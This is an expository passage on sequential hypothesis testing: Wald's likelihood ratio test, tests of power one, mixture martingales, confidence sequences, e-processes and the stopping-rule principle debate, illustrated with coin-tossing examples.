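The test ends with the logarithm near ln 19, or 2.944, or near −2.944. With a fair coin, it ends near the positive value 5% of the time and near the negative value 95% of the time, so its final value averages about −2.65. Dividing this by −0.0204, the average change per toss, gives an average of 130 tosses. The same calculation for the biased coin gives 132. Overshoot raises both averages slightly, but neither can exceed 144.

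A test with a fixed sample needs enough tosses to separate two expected counts of heads, 0.5n and 0.6n. For both error rates to be 5%, a cut-off between the two counts must be 1.645 standard deviations from each. The standard deviations are 0.5√n and 0.49√n, so 0.1n = 1.645 × 0.99√n and n is about 265. Wald's test takes about half as many tosses on average. For the coins with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, the fixed test needs 23 tosses to bring both error rates below 5%. The sequential test with thresholds of 32 and 1/32 needs 14.1 on average and has lower error rates.

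These are averages, and the length of a single test varies widely. When the coin is fair, about one test in ten runs past 265 tosses.

### The optimality theorem and its limits

According to Schneeweiss, Wald could prove in his 1947 book only that his test came close to the smallest possible average sample size. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) gives the full result. Any test whose two error rates are no higher than those of a sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many observations on average, whether the null or the alternative hypothesis is true.

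The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong, because a rival test can't use fewer tosses on biased coins even if it uses more on fair ones.

An intuitive argument assumes that each toss costs money and each wrong verdict costs more. The money for earlier tosses is already spent, so the inspector needs to consider only whether further tosses are worth their cost. With two simple hypotheses and independent observations, the answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over the other. A ratio of 10 puts the inspector in the same position at toss 30 as at toss 300, so there is no reason to move the thresholds as the data accumulate.

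Both conditions matter. If observations depend on one another, the past may affect what comes next in ways the ratio doesn't capture. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of Tze Leung Lai's work, covers the weaker results showing that the test is still near-optimal for such data. Dörpinghaus and colleagues describe these results as holding under broad conditions as the error probabilities tend to zero.

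The other condition, that one of the two hypotheses is exactly true, is harder to meet in practice. Nobody believes that a drug lowers blood pressure in exactly 50% or exactly 60% of pairs. Wald's identity also gives the averages for other true values, here without overshoot.

| True probability of heads | Chance of the verdict "biased", 5% error rates | Average tosses, 5% error rates | Average tosses, 0.1% error rates |
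|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.3% | 72 | 170 |
| 0.50 | 5% | 130 | 338 |
| 0.55 | 50% | 213 | 1,172 |
| 0.60 | 95% | 132 | 342 |
| 0.65 | 99.8% | 73 | 171 |
| Fixed sample, for comparison | | 265 | 936 |

The test ends sooner, on average, if the coin is more biased than the alternative or biased the other way. It takes longer if the coin's bias falls between the two hypotheses. At about 0.55, the logarithm of the ratio has no upward or downward trend, so it reaches a threshold only by chance. With 5% error rates, the average number of tosses at that bias is still below the fixed sample of 265. With 1% error rates the two are about equal, at 519 and 530. With 0.1% error rates the thresholds are 999 and 1/999, and the average is 1,172 tosses, a quarter more than the fixed sample of 936.

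The wait is long midway between the two hypotheses because a trendless sum spreads out slowly. Its average square grows by 0.0407 per toss, so the average wait is the square of the threshold's logarithm divided by 0.0407. For a threshold of 999 that is 6.907²/0.0407, or about 1,170 tosses. When one of the two hypotheses is true, the wait is proportional to the logarithm, not its square. The fixed sample size also grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm, so for small enough error rates the sequential test must need more tosses on average than the fixed sample in the midway case. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential probability ratio test* gives this warning in general form, and Lai says the excess can be considerable.

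Wald's test uses the most observations when the true value is halfway between the hypotheses, even though the inspector may not care much which verdict comes out in that case. In 1957 Kiefer and Weiss asked which test minimises the average sample size at such an in-between value. Gary Lorden's 1976 test, which is close to the best possible, runs two likelihood ratios at once. For the coin, one compares 0.55 with 0.5 and the other compares 0.55 with 0.6. The inspector stops when either ratio is large enough and rejects the hypothesis that ratio compares with 0.55. Wald's test has no maximum length, but with thresholds of 20 Lorden's cannot last longer than about 720 tosses, because every toss, heads or tails, raises the product of the two ratios.

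A planner can also limit the length of Wald's test, but must then decide what verdict to give if the ratio is still between the thresholds at the limit, and that changes both error rates. Wojton and colleagues cite a US military handbook on reliability testing that uses Wald's test and tells planners to budget for the maximum allowed duration instead of the expected one.

The test needs more observations when the true value lies between the two hypotheses, but a badly chosen alternative does not change the false alarm rate, which depends only on how the test behaves when the null hypothesis is true. Barnard made the same point about sequential methods in 1946, writing that wrong guesses about the result affect the amount of work and not the validity of the conclusions, a passage that Wojton and colleagues quote.

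### After the first verdict

The 5% error rates apply to an inspector who stops as soon as the ratio leaves the interval between the thresholds and gives the verdict for the side where it left. Under this rule, sequences that end at the upper threshold are about 19 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, whether they took 20 tosses or 400. Dörpinghaus and colleagues prove that in an optimal test, the decision time carries no information about which hypothesis is true beyond the decision itself. They use this result as a check on any device that makes such decisions. If its verdicts of one kind take different times depending on whether they are right, the device is not using all the information in its data.

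This differs from stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, where an early crossing is better evidence than a late one. This also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true. If neither has to be true, a very long test hints that the truth lies between them.

Suppose the inspector wrongly declares a fair coin biased and keeps tossing. The ratio tends to zero when the coin is fair, so it is certain to reach 1/19 eventually, which reverses the verdict. On average this takes about 290 more tosses. A correct verdict of "fair" is much less likely to be reversed, because the ratio would have to climb from 1/19 to 19, a factor of 361. By Ville's inequality, the chance of that is at most 1 in 361.

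Wald's upper threshold is 19, rather than the 20 required by Ville's inequality, because the inspector also stops at the lower threshold. If the inspector ignored the lower threshold and tossed for ever, the chance of a false alarm with a fair coin would be 5% plus 1/361 of the remaining 95%, which is 5.26%, or 1/19. Stopping at the lower threshold removes the extra 0.26%.

Wald's two error rates apply only to the first verdict. He derived them by counting each sequence under the threshold it reaches first, so reaching the other threshold later doesn't change the count. An inspector who planned to toss 1,000 times and report whichever threshold the ratio had reached most recently would be using a different rule, and would have to work out its error rates separately. Those rates might well be lower, because the extra tosses could reverse many wrong verdicts.

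The test is open to abuse if the inspector can choose which verdict to report. With a true probability of about 0.5503, the ratio has no trend and would keep alternating between 19 and 1/19 for as long as the tossing continued, so the inspector could get either verdict by waiting.

Ammunition inspectors rarely had that opportunity. Their verdict settled what happened to the lot, and in the invented example, rejected shells would be destroyed. The ratio then started again at 1 for the next lot. Restarting the ratio within a single stream to detect a change is a different use of the test and needs its own error rates. In lot inspection, the 5% is a long-run rate over many separate decisions. If 1,000 lots were exactly at the acceptable failure rate, about 50 would be wrongly rejected, and nobody would find out which ones.

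## A coin tossed without end

Wald's inspector had to pass or reject every lot, so the test needed two thresholds. Suppose that tosses take almost no effort and that only a verdict of bias would lead to any action. The tester can then drop the lower threshold, declare the coin biased if the likelihood ratio ever reaches 20, and otherwise keep tossing forever. By Ville's inequality, the chance of declaring a fair coin biased is at most 5%.

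If the tester has guessed the bias correctly, the test is certain to conclude eventually that the coin is biased. When the true probability of heads is 0.6, this takes about 150 tosses on average. But if the true probability is 0.52 and the tester still assumes 0.6, the ratio tends to fall and has only about a 16% chance of ever reaching 20. The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. Between 1967 and 1974 Donald Darling, Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund built *tests of power one*, which reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair with probability at most α if it is fair and with probability 1 if it is biased, whatever the bias.

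Lai (2009), in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*, recounts how the tests developed, partly from memory, as he was a graduate student at Columbia while Robbins and Siegmund worked on them there. Darling and Robbins first divided the stream into blocks and used a different alternative and threshold in each. With thresholds of 40, 120, 240 and so on, for example, the chances of a false alarm in successive blocks are at most 1/40, 1/120, 1/240 and so on, which add up to 1/20. In 1968 Robbins and Siegmund found a much simpler method that uses all the alternatives at once. Robbins described it in his Wald Lectures, the basis of Robbins (1970), *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*.

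### Averaging over every bias

Imagine a syndicate that divides a starting wealth of 1 equally among many bettors, one for each possible probability of heads p between 0 and 1. Each bets against the fair coin as if p were the truth. After h heads in n tosses, the bettor who backs p has multiplied their share by 2ⁿ × pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ. The syndicate's wealth is the average of these multiples over all values of p, which is

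M = 2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n,h)),

where C(n,h) is the number of ways to arrange h heads among n tosses. Each member plays a fair game if the coin is fair, so the syndicate does too, and M is a test martingale. Statisticians call it a *mixture martingale*.

The formula contains n + 1 because a coin with a randomly chosen bias is equally likely to give any number of heads from 0 to n. Suppose we pick n + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, use the first as the coin's bias, and count each of the others as a head if it is smaller than the first. The first number is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so every count of heads is equally likely. Each count therefore has probability 1/(n + 1), and M is that probability divided by the probability of the same count from a fair coin.

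A single bettor could earn the same wealth. After h heads in n tosses, another head multiplies M by 2(h + 1)/(n + 2), as it would for someone who bet as if the chance of heads were (h + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate is 1/2 before the first toss, so M stays at 1 after that toss, and later estimates depend on the record so far. Robbins and Siegmund also built tests this way, re-estimating the unknown quantity before each observation from the earlier ones. The bets stay fair because each estimate uses only earlier tosses.

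The tester declares the coin biased if M ever reaches 20. This cannot happen before the eighth toss, because seven heads in a row give an M of only 16, and eight give 256/9, or about 28.4.

For long records, M is close to √(π/2n) × e^(z²/2), where z is the standardised sum of the previous sections, the lead of heads over tails divided by √n. If the coin is biased, z² grows in proportion to n, while the first factor shrinks only as 1/√n. M therefore grows exponentially in the long run and passes 20, so the test always detects a biased coin.

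The false alarm rate is only slightly below 5%. The test is certain to reject a coin whose bias is chosen at random, so by Wald's argument about sequences, it rejects a fair coin with probability at most 1/20. The probability is below 1/20 only because M can overshoot the threshold of 20, as when an eighth straight head takes it from 16 to 28.4.

### Sixty-six heads in a hundred

At 100 tosses, M is 11.5 with 65 heads and 21.6 with 66, so the tester needs at least 66 heads, or at most 34, to reject at that point. A single two-sided test planned for 100 tosses could reject with 61 heads. The ordinary p-value is then 0.035, but M is 1.39, which is hardly any evidence against the fair coin.

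An *anytime-valid p-value* puts the two tests on the same scale. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that this p-value is at or below α at any stopping time, planned or not, is at most α, for every α between 0 and 1. One way to compute it is to divide 1 by the highest value M has reached so far. If M peaks at the hundredth toss, 66 heads give an anytime-valid p-value of 0.046 and an ordinary one of 0.0018, while 61 heads give 0.72 and 0.035. Unlike an ordinary p-value, an anytime-valid p-value computed this way never rises as data arrive, because the highest value of M so far cannot decrease.

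The tester can test every other possible bias the same way. Against the hypothesis that heads has probability q, the syndicate's wealth is 1/((n + 1) × P(h heads, if the probability is q)). The tester keeps every q against which the wealth is still below 20, that is, every q that gives the observed count a probability above 0.05/(n + 1). The values kept after each toss form an interval, and the intervals together form a *confidence sequence*, a sequence of intervals that all contain the true value at once with at least a stated probability, here 95%. The true value is excluded only if the wealth against it reaches 20, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that to 5%.

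After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the confidence sequence runs from 0.44 to 0.75, while an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. The table compares the two methods for larger samples. The last two columns show the half-width of the interval when exactly half the tosses are heads.

| Tosses | Heads needed, one planned look | Heads needed, test of power one | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
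|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 66 | ±0.098 | ±0.155 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 556 | ±0.031 | ±0.056 |
| 10,000 | 5,099 | 5,193 | ±0.0098 | ±0.0192 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,981 | 502,200 | ±0.00098 | ±0.0022 |

The confidence sequence is 1.6 times as wide as the ordinary interval at 100 tosses and 2.2 times as wide at a million. The gap is similar for continuous measurements. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues give a confidence sequence for the mean of normally distributed data that is ±0.33 after 100 observations with a standard deviation of 1, compared with ±0.20 for the ordinary interval.

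Some widening, measured in standard errors, is unavoidable. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the standardised sum of a fair coin keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln n), so a confidence sequence whose half-width stayed below this by a fixed proportion would, with probability 1, eventually exclude the true value. The syndicate's half-width is about √(ln n + 5.5) standard errors, which grows faster than necessary. *Performance of Test Supermartingale Confidence Intervals for the Success Probability*, a study of such intervals for coin-like trials, attributes this partly to a poor choice of martingale.

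Robbins and Siegmund showed that the syndicate's threshold can grow as slowly as possible if the syndicate divides its money unequally, with more of it on biases close to one half. The blocks of Darling and Robbins suggest why. If each block is ten times as long as the one before, then after n tosses the stream is in block i, where i is roughly the logarithm of n. The thresholds 40, 120, 240 grow roughly as i², so the logarithm of the threshold grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. This slower growth helps mainly in very long streams, because the slowest-growing thresholds usually start out higher.

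### What silence means

How long the tester waits depends heavily on the bias. Wald's method of approximation, with an allowance for the unknown alternative, gives an average of roughly 250 tosses for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, 1,200 at 55%, 38,000 at 51% and 5 million at 50.1%. Robbins and Siegmund (1974) worked out approximations of this kind for a class of tests in *The Expected Sample Size of Some Tests of Power One*. Lai (1977), in *Power-One Tests Based on Sample Sums*, studied how the wait grows as the truth approaches the null hypothesis. Roger Farrell had found a lower limit for that wait in 1964, and tests whose thresholds follow the iterated logarithm attain it.

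A million tosses without a rejection is therefore what one would expect from a fair coin, and also from a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time. The test can never conclude that a coin is fair, but the confidence sequence can limit how biased it might be. If half of a million tosses are heads, the sequence excludes every probability of heads more than 0.0022 from one half. A tester who has decided that a bias of 0.005 would not matter can then stop and report that any bias is too small to matter, with the same 5% limit on error. This claim is weaker than fairness, and it depends on the tester's choice of how large a bias matters.

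Jerzy Neyman, who had helped to create the theory of fixed-sample tests, praised Robbins's tests in 1971 as "a remarkable achievement". But Lai writes that limits on time and resources have made open-ended tests infeasible in practice. This objection is weaker for online experiments, where visitors arrive in a stream and their responses come in quickly, as Howard and colleagues describe. These experiments also end eventually, though, which raises the question of how much the tester gave up for a guarantee that would have lasted longer.

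### Null hypotheses with many distributions

The fair coin is a single distribution, but most null hypotheses in practice include many. For example, the null hypothesis might be that tosses of a coin are independent and all have the same unknown probability of heads. The sequence HTHTHTHT looks like evidence against this hypothesis because heads and tails alternate too regularly.

No test martingale can gain wealth from that evidence. Suppose a bet pays a for each unit staked if the toss is heads and b if it is tails. The bet must not favour the bettor under any coin in the null hypothesis. One such coin always lands heads, so a can be at most 1, and another always lands tails, so b can be at most 1. The bettor can therefore never make money. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues report the same obstacle when testing *exchangeability*, the hypothesis that the order of the observations carries no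 information.

The solution is to play a separate game against each coin in the null hypothesis and report only the lowest wealth. Take a record that alternates perfectly for 20 tosses, and let the rival hypothesis be that the chance of heads depends on the previous toss in some unknown way. Averaging over the unknown chances, as the syndicate did, gives this record a probability of 1/2 × 1/11 × 1/10, or 1/220. Of all the coins in the null hypothesis, the fair one makes the record most probable, at 1 in 1,048,576. The lowest wealth is therefore the 4,766 earned against the fair coin. After the first ten tosses it was 17.

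The lowest wealth over these games is an example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time under every distribution in the null hypothesis. If someone is tossing an ordinary coin, the wealth in the game against that particular coin has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the tester stops, and the lowest wealth is never higher than that wealth. The tester can therefore reject the null hypothesis when the lowest wealth reaches 20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%, without knowing which coin it is.

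Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues describe a second solution, in which the bettor ignores some of the data so that useful fair bets become possible again. They credit the field's recent revival largely to the first general methods for null hypotheses of this kind.

### Why there is always a martingale

Tests, p-values, confidence sequences and e-processes all seem to depend on fair bets, and one might wonder whether some cleverer device would do better. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues proved that none would. A method is *admissible* if no other valid method is always at least as good and sometimes better. Their theorem is that every admissible anytime-valid method must use nonnegative martingales, openly or not. (For p-values a slightly different object, which they call a max-martingale, may take their place.)

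Suppose we test the single null hypothesis that a coin is fair, using any rule that has a 5% chance of ever rejecting it when it is true. At any point, let R be the chance that the rule ever rejects, given the tosses so far and assuming the coin is fair. R is 5% before the first toss and 100% when the rule rejects. If the coin is fair, R stays the same on average, because its current value is the average of its possible values after the next toss.

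Multiplying R by 20 gives a process that starts at 1, is never negative and stays level on average, which makes it a test martingale. It reaches 20 no later than the original rule rejects, so the tester could have rejected when this martingale reached 20 and lost nothing. The tester may even reject sooner, because R reaches 1 as soon as eventual rejection becomes certain, which can happen before the original rule rejects.

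When the null hypothesis contains many distributions, the theorem requires a martingale for each of them. The converse fails in that case, because a method can use a martingale for each distribution and still be worse than another method. The theorem doesn't require calculating R, which could be very hard for a complicated rule.

### The price of a guarantee that never expires

A test that must stay valid forever has to reserve part of its 5% false-alarm probability for later tosses, so it requires more evidence now. For example, if 50 of the first 100 tosses are heads, M is 0.124, and a fair coin still has up to a 0.6% chance of causing a false alarm later.

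For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a two-sided fixed-sample test with 90% power needs about 260 tosses. The test of power one takes about 250 on average, so it saves almost nothing, unlike Wald's test, which is designed for a known alternative and can stop in favour of the null. But about one run in ten takes more than roughly 500 tosses, so a tester who wants the same 90% chance of a verdict has to be ready for a sample nearly twice as large.

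Researchers usually measure the loss of power by fixing a maximum sample size and counting how many real effects each method has found by then. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) takes 100 normally distributed observations with a true mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, and tests whether the mean is zero. The ordinary one-sided test rejects with probability 91%. A likelihood ratio set to the true mean crosses its threshold within the 100 observations with probability 79%, and one that estimates the mean as the data arrive does so with probability 47%. These comparisons count every unfinished run as a failure, though some would have ended in rejection with more data, so they are right only for someone who has to stop at 100.

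Koning and van Meer's proposal is for that person. They begin with the ordinary test planned for N observations and track the probability that it will reject, given the data so far and assuming the null hypothesis. This is the quantity R from the argument above, applied to a fixed-sample test. In the coin example the test rejects at 61 or more heads out of 100, or at 39 or fewer, so R starts at 0.035. After 43 heads in the first 60 tosses, the test will reject if at least 18 of the last 40 are heads, so R is 0.79. By the hundredth toss R is either 0 or 1 and agrees with the ordinary test, so the method has the same power as the ordinary test at N while also being valid at every earlier moment.

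But the method seldom rejects before N. R equals 1 only when no remaining data could change the result, as with the inspector who could stop at the fifth failed shell. With normally distributed data that never happens early, because a single extreme observation at the end could always reverse the result. Koning and van Meer interpret a value of R below 1 as progress towards a rejection, and show that it can serve as the significance level of a further experiment. A tester who runs out of money after those 60 tosses may later run a new test at a level of 79%, and the chance of a false alarm over both stages is still at most 3.5%. The method requires N to be chosen in advance, and when the null hypothesis contains many distributions, it is not always clear which tests to combine.

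To stop early, the tester must accept less than certainty. If R starts at 0.035, Ville's inequality limits the probability that it ever reaches 0.71 to 0.035/0.71, or just under 5%. Koning and van Meer trace the idea of rejecting at such a threshold to Lan and colleagues in 1982. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, develop it further by running the final test at 4.75% instead of 5% and finding the threshold for R by simulation, which leaves less of the 5% unused than Ville's inequality does. In one of their examples, an ordinary test has 90% power, theirs has 91% with a maximum sample about 2% larger, and an open-ended method has 44%. When the null hypothesis is false, their test typically uses 20% to 25% fewer observations than the fixed sample.

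They also applied the method to the completed International Stroke Trial, which compared deaths among 19,397 patients with and without aspirin. The method reached its threshold after 7 months of a 15-month record. The trial's final analysis was already known to be significant, so the example shows how much earlier the method could stop a trial but does not test its error rate.

Holmes and Walker say that their approach removes the need for martingales. This does not contradict the theorem of Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, because the chance that Holmes and Walker's test ever rejects, updated after each observation, is a martingale whether or not anyone calculates it.

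The tester's sacrifice is clearest at the start of a stream. This table shows how many heads each method needs to reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair, using the predicted verdict at 100 tosses with a threshold of 0.71.

| Tosses so far | Test of power one | Predicted verdict at 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | impossible |
| 40 | 30 | 33 |
| 60 | 42 | 43 |
| 80 | 55 | 52 |
| 100 | 66 | 61 |

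Even after 20 heads in 20 tosses, the second method would not reject, because it assumes that the other 80 tosses come from a fair coin, which has only a 46% chance of supplying the 41 heads still needed. The test of power one would have rejected at the eighth head, and by the twentieth M is nearly 50,000. So "free" refers to the power at the planned end. A tester who expects a small bias and has a firm maximum number of tosses should prefer the predicted verdict, unless the coin might be a trick one.

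Koning and van Meer also show that, for independent observations from the same distribution, their construction gives Wald's likelihood ratio when N is very large and the significance level of the final test is very small. An open-ended test therefore behaves like a fixed-sample test planned for a very large sample, which explains why it does comparatively badly when stopped at 100 observations.

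### Other ways to pay less

A tester with a fixed horizon can keep the same e-process and lower its threshold. Ville's threshold of 1/α is high enough for the worst possible martingale over unlimited time, and a particular martingale over a limited time usually crosses it less often. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, simulate many streams in which the null hypothesis is true and record the highest value the e-process reaches in each. With 99 simulated streams and α at 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest of these peaks. If the null hypothesis is true, the real stream is one more of the same kind, so its peak is among the top five of the hundred with probability at most 5%.

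The three tosses in the first section are few enough to do this without simulation. If the tester accepts a false alarm rate of 1/8, Ville's inequality gives a threshold of 8, which no path can reach in three tosses. But only one path in eight, HHH, rises above 2.25, so the tester can use that as the threshold and still keep the false alarm rate to 1/8. The lower threshold is valid only for the chosen horizon. It also requires data from the null hypothesis, which must be simple enough for one kind of simulated stream to represent.

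Other methods relax the guarantee. An online shop that tests the average value of its orders doesn't know how much orders vary and has to estimate this from the data, so the bets are only approximately fair. Massiani, Schulze and Mollenhauer (2026), in *Asymptotic e-processes*, show how these small errors build up. If each bet favours the bettor by a tenth of a percent, expected wealth under the null hypothesis is 2.7 after 1,000 observations and 148 after 5,000, and Ville's bound no longer applies. Their *asymptotic e-processes* therefore limit how long the stream can be monitored. This horizon can lengthen as the estimates improve, but slowly enough that the total error stays small. The false alarm rate is at most α only in the limit.

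Bibaut, Kallus and Lindon (2022), in *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations*, deal with the same problem by starting to monitor only after a burn-in period, by which time the running total behaves much like a total of normally distributed data. They prove that the false alarm rate approaches α as the burn-in grows, and that the average time to rejection comes close to the best possible for very small α or very small effects. The tester cannot stop during the burn-in, and for any particular burn-in length the false alarm rate is only approximately α, with no guaranteed limit.

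The shop may well find this trade-off worthwhile. It has thousands of orders, so a burn-in of a few hundred uses only a small share of them, and ordinary confidence intervals rest on the same kind of approximation. An exact method that assumes the wrong distribution would have a worse error rate than either. For the coin, there is nothing to estimate under the null hypothesis, and the exact test has no added drawbacks.

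### Rules that are right in the end

All of these methods mark a first moment of decision and limit the chance that the decision is wrong. A different kind of rule gives a verdict of "fair" or "biased" after every toss, and the verdict can change as tosses accumulate. For example, the tester could run an ordinary test after each toss, using a significance level of 1/n² at toss n. With a fair coin, the expected number of wrong verdicts is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., or about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many verdicts are wrong. With a biased coin, the standardised sum grows in proportion to √n and the test's cut-off grows much more slowly, so eventually every verdict is "biased".

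Statisticians call this an *almost sure* or limiting test. Unlike a test of power one, it reaches the verdict "fair" when the coin is fair, and keeps that verdict. Thomas Cover showed in 1973 that a rule can use the tosses of a coin to decide whether the probability of heads is a rational number, with only finitely many wrong answers. The exceptions are certain irrational probabilities that have total length zero on the line from 0 to 1. In 1994, Amir Dembo and Yuval Peres gave a general condition under which such rules can tell two hypotheses apart.

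No tester can announce the answer to Cover's question with a known chance of error, because any finite record of tosses is almost equally probable whether the chance of heads is a rational number or an irrational one very close to it. The rule is right from some toss onwards, but the tester can't recognise that toss when it comes. The time of the last wrong verdict is not a stopping time, for the same reason that the last crossing of a threshold is not.

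Either kind of rule can use the syndicate's wealth, M. With a fair coin, M tends to zero because the peaks of the standardised sum grow too slowly to make up for the factor of 1/√n. With a biased coin, M grows without limit. A tester who says "biased" whenever M is at least 1 and "fair" otherwise will therefore be wrong only finitely often, whichever coin it is. At 100 tosses, the tester says "biased" if there are 61 or more heads, the same threshold as in the ordinary two-sided test.

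Ville's inequality gives no useful bound for a threshold of 1, since it only limits the chance of reaching 1 to 100%. M equals 1 after the first toss, so this rule begins by calling every coin biased. If the tester waits for M to reach 20 instead, the chance of ever calling a fair coin biased is at most 5%, but a fair coin that never reaches 20 never gets a verdict.

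## Two experimenters with the same data and different stopping rules

Ruth and Tom each test whether a coin favours heads. Ruth plans to toss it twelve times, and Tom plans to toss it until the third tail. They happen to get the same tosses in the same order, nine heads and three tails, with a tail last. *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (Lindley and Phillips, 1976) helped make this a standard case in arguments about statistics.

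Ruth's p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives nine or more heads in twelve tosses, which is (220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4096, or 0.073. Tom's is the probability of nine or more heads before the third tail. That happens exactly when the first eleven tosses contain at most two tails, so it is (1 + 11 + 55)/2048, or 0.033. At the 5% level Tom rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and Ruth does not.

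The gap comes entirely from the probability of the observed result under each plan. The more extreme results have the same probability under both plans, 79/4096, because getting ten or more heads before the third tail means getting at most two tails in the first twelve tosses. But nine heads and three tails can come in 220 orders, and Ruth counts them all. Tom counts only the 55 that end in a tail, because in the other 165 he would have stopped earlier.

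The *likelihood function* gives the probability of the data for each possible value of the unknown quantity, here the probability of heads, p. Ruth's is 220p⁹(1 − p)³ and Tom's is 55p⁹(1 − p)³. Hers is four times his at every p, so the factor of four cancels from any likelihood ratio. Under either plan, the data are 4.8 times as probable if p = 3/4 as if p = 1/2, and they are most probable at p = 3/4.

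The plan affects estimates as well as tests. An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Ruth's unbiased estimate of the chance of tails is 3/12, while Tom's is 2/11, because his experiment always ends on a tail and so slightly over-represents tails.

### The argument for ignoring the plan

The *stopping rule principle* holds that the evidence in a set of data does not depend on the rule that ended its collection. George Barnard put it forward in the late 1940s, originally arguing that the stopping rule is only an intention in the experimenter's head, which nobody judging the experiment can know. Leonard Savage, who became the principle's best-known advocate, learned it from Barnard in 1952 and at first thought it scandalous. He recalled this at a 1959 meeting recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), adding that he could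 now scarcely believe anyone would resist "an idea so patently right".

A more general argument uses the *likelihood principle*, which says that two results with proportional likelihood functions carry the same evidence about the unknown quantity. After any toss, the chance that an experimenter continues may depend on the tosses so far, but given those tosses it does not depend on p. The stopping rule therefore multiplies the probability of the record by the same number for every p, so the likelihood functions stay proportional and the stopping rule principle follows.

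The argument does not cover stopping rules that carry extra information. If Tom had secretly tossed the coin a thousand times beforehand and chosen his plan based on the result, learning his plan would reveal something about the coin. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, restricts the principle to *noninformative* rules, meaning those that provide no information about the hypothesis beyond the data.

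Bayesian statistics satisfies the principle when the prior does not depend on the plan. A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before the data, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. The *Bayes factor* is the number by which the data multiply the odds between two hypotheses. When a hypothesis allows many values of p, the probability of the data under it is an average over those values, weighted by the prior. Suppose Ruth and Tom both give a probability of one half to the coin being fair and, if it is not fair, consider every p between 1/2 and 1 equally plausible. The Bayes factor against the fair coin is 2.7 for both of them, and the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 27%.

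Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, criticized p-values in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures* (1990). Calculating a p-value requires a list of the results that could have occurred, called the sample space, and Lindley argued that this list is often arbitrary. A botanist's sample may be the size it is because some of the plants died or the money ran out, yet the statistician treats the size as if it had been fixed in advance. When critics ask a Bayesian "where did you get that prior?", Lindley suggested answering "where did you get that sample space?"

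The wealth of someone betting against the fair coin also depends only on the tosses, so Ruth and Tom would report the same wealth. One criterion for a good measure of evidence in *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) is that the reason an experiment stopped should not change the value of its results.

### Armitage's objection

Peter Armitage agreed at the 1959 meeting that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule, but he considered this a flaw. If an investigator deliberately stopped once the data had departed far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Armitage asked whether Bayesian methods, like significance tests with a fixed threshold, are certain to reject a true hypothesis if the experimenter keeps collecting data indefinitely.

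The philosopher Deborah Mayo has since pressed the point in *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2014), arguing that someone who ignores the stopping rule can find evidence for a claim that has hardly been tested. On Mayo's view, a claim earns support only by passing a test that it would probably have failed if it were false, so an experimenter who will continue until the data look favourable has not set such a test.

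Fletcher calculates how much a stopping rule can matter even in a very short experiment. An experimenter compares a fair coin with one that lands heads 60% of the time, and stops as soon as the data favour the 60% coin at all, or after seven tosses if they never do. If the coin is fair, the data will favour the wrong hypothesis with probability 73%, compared with 50% if the experimenter always tosses seven times. Fletcher argues that anyone who accepts the stopping rule principle must say that this difference in reliability has no bearing on the strength of the evidence.

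The wrong results in this example are common but weak. Half of the experiments reach a likelihood ratio of 1.2 on the first toss, and later successes end with ratios between 1.06 and 1.15. The remaining 27% end with an average ratio of about 0.53, which favours the fair coin more strongly than the successes favour the biased one. The average over all experiments is exactly 1, as for any fair bet. Continuing to toss makes misleading evidence more common here but also weaker, and someone who treats a ratio of 1.2 as weak evidence will not be badly misled.

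By 1959 Barnard had narrowed his view that the stopping rule is irrelevant. He still held it for choosing among fully specified hypotheses, but he thought the stopping rule mattered when an investigator wants to know whether data fit a single hypothesis and has not specified any alternative. If someone sets out to prove extrasensory perception by guessing cards until the result is significant at one in ten thousand, Barnard would consider how long it took. Savage replied that the alternative is clear enough even there, since a person with the ability should score above chance.

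### How often persistence pays

Savage replied to Armitage that an experimenter can no more be sure of sampling to an unjustified conclusion than of building a perpetual-motion machine. He gave the example of an urn that contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. An experimenter who wants to prove that it is mostly red draws balls, replacing each one, until the likelihood ratio exceeds 10. Each red ball triples the ratio and each black ball divides it by three, so the experimenter needs three more reds than blacks, which gives a ratio of 27. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever getting there is 1/27, and otherwise the draws go on for ever.

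Kerridge published the general bound in 1963. If a simple null hypothesis is true and starts at even odds, the chance that the odds against it ever reach k to 1 is at most 1/k, whatever the stopping rule. Because the null hypothesis is simple, the Bayes factor against it is a test martingale, so the bound follows from Ville's inequality.

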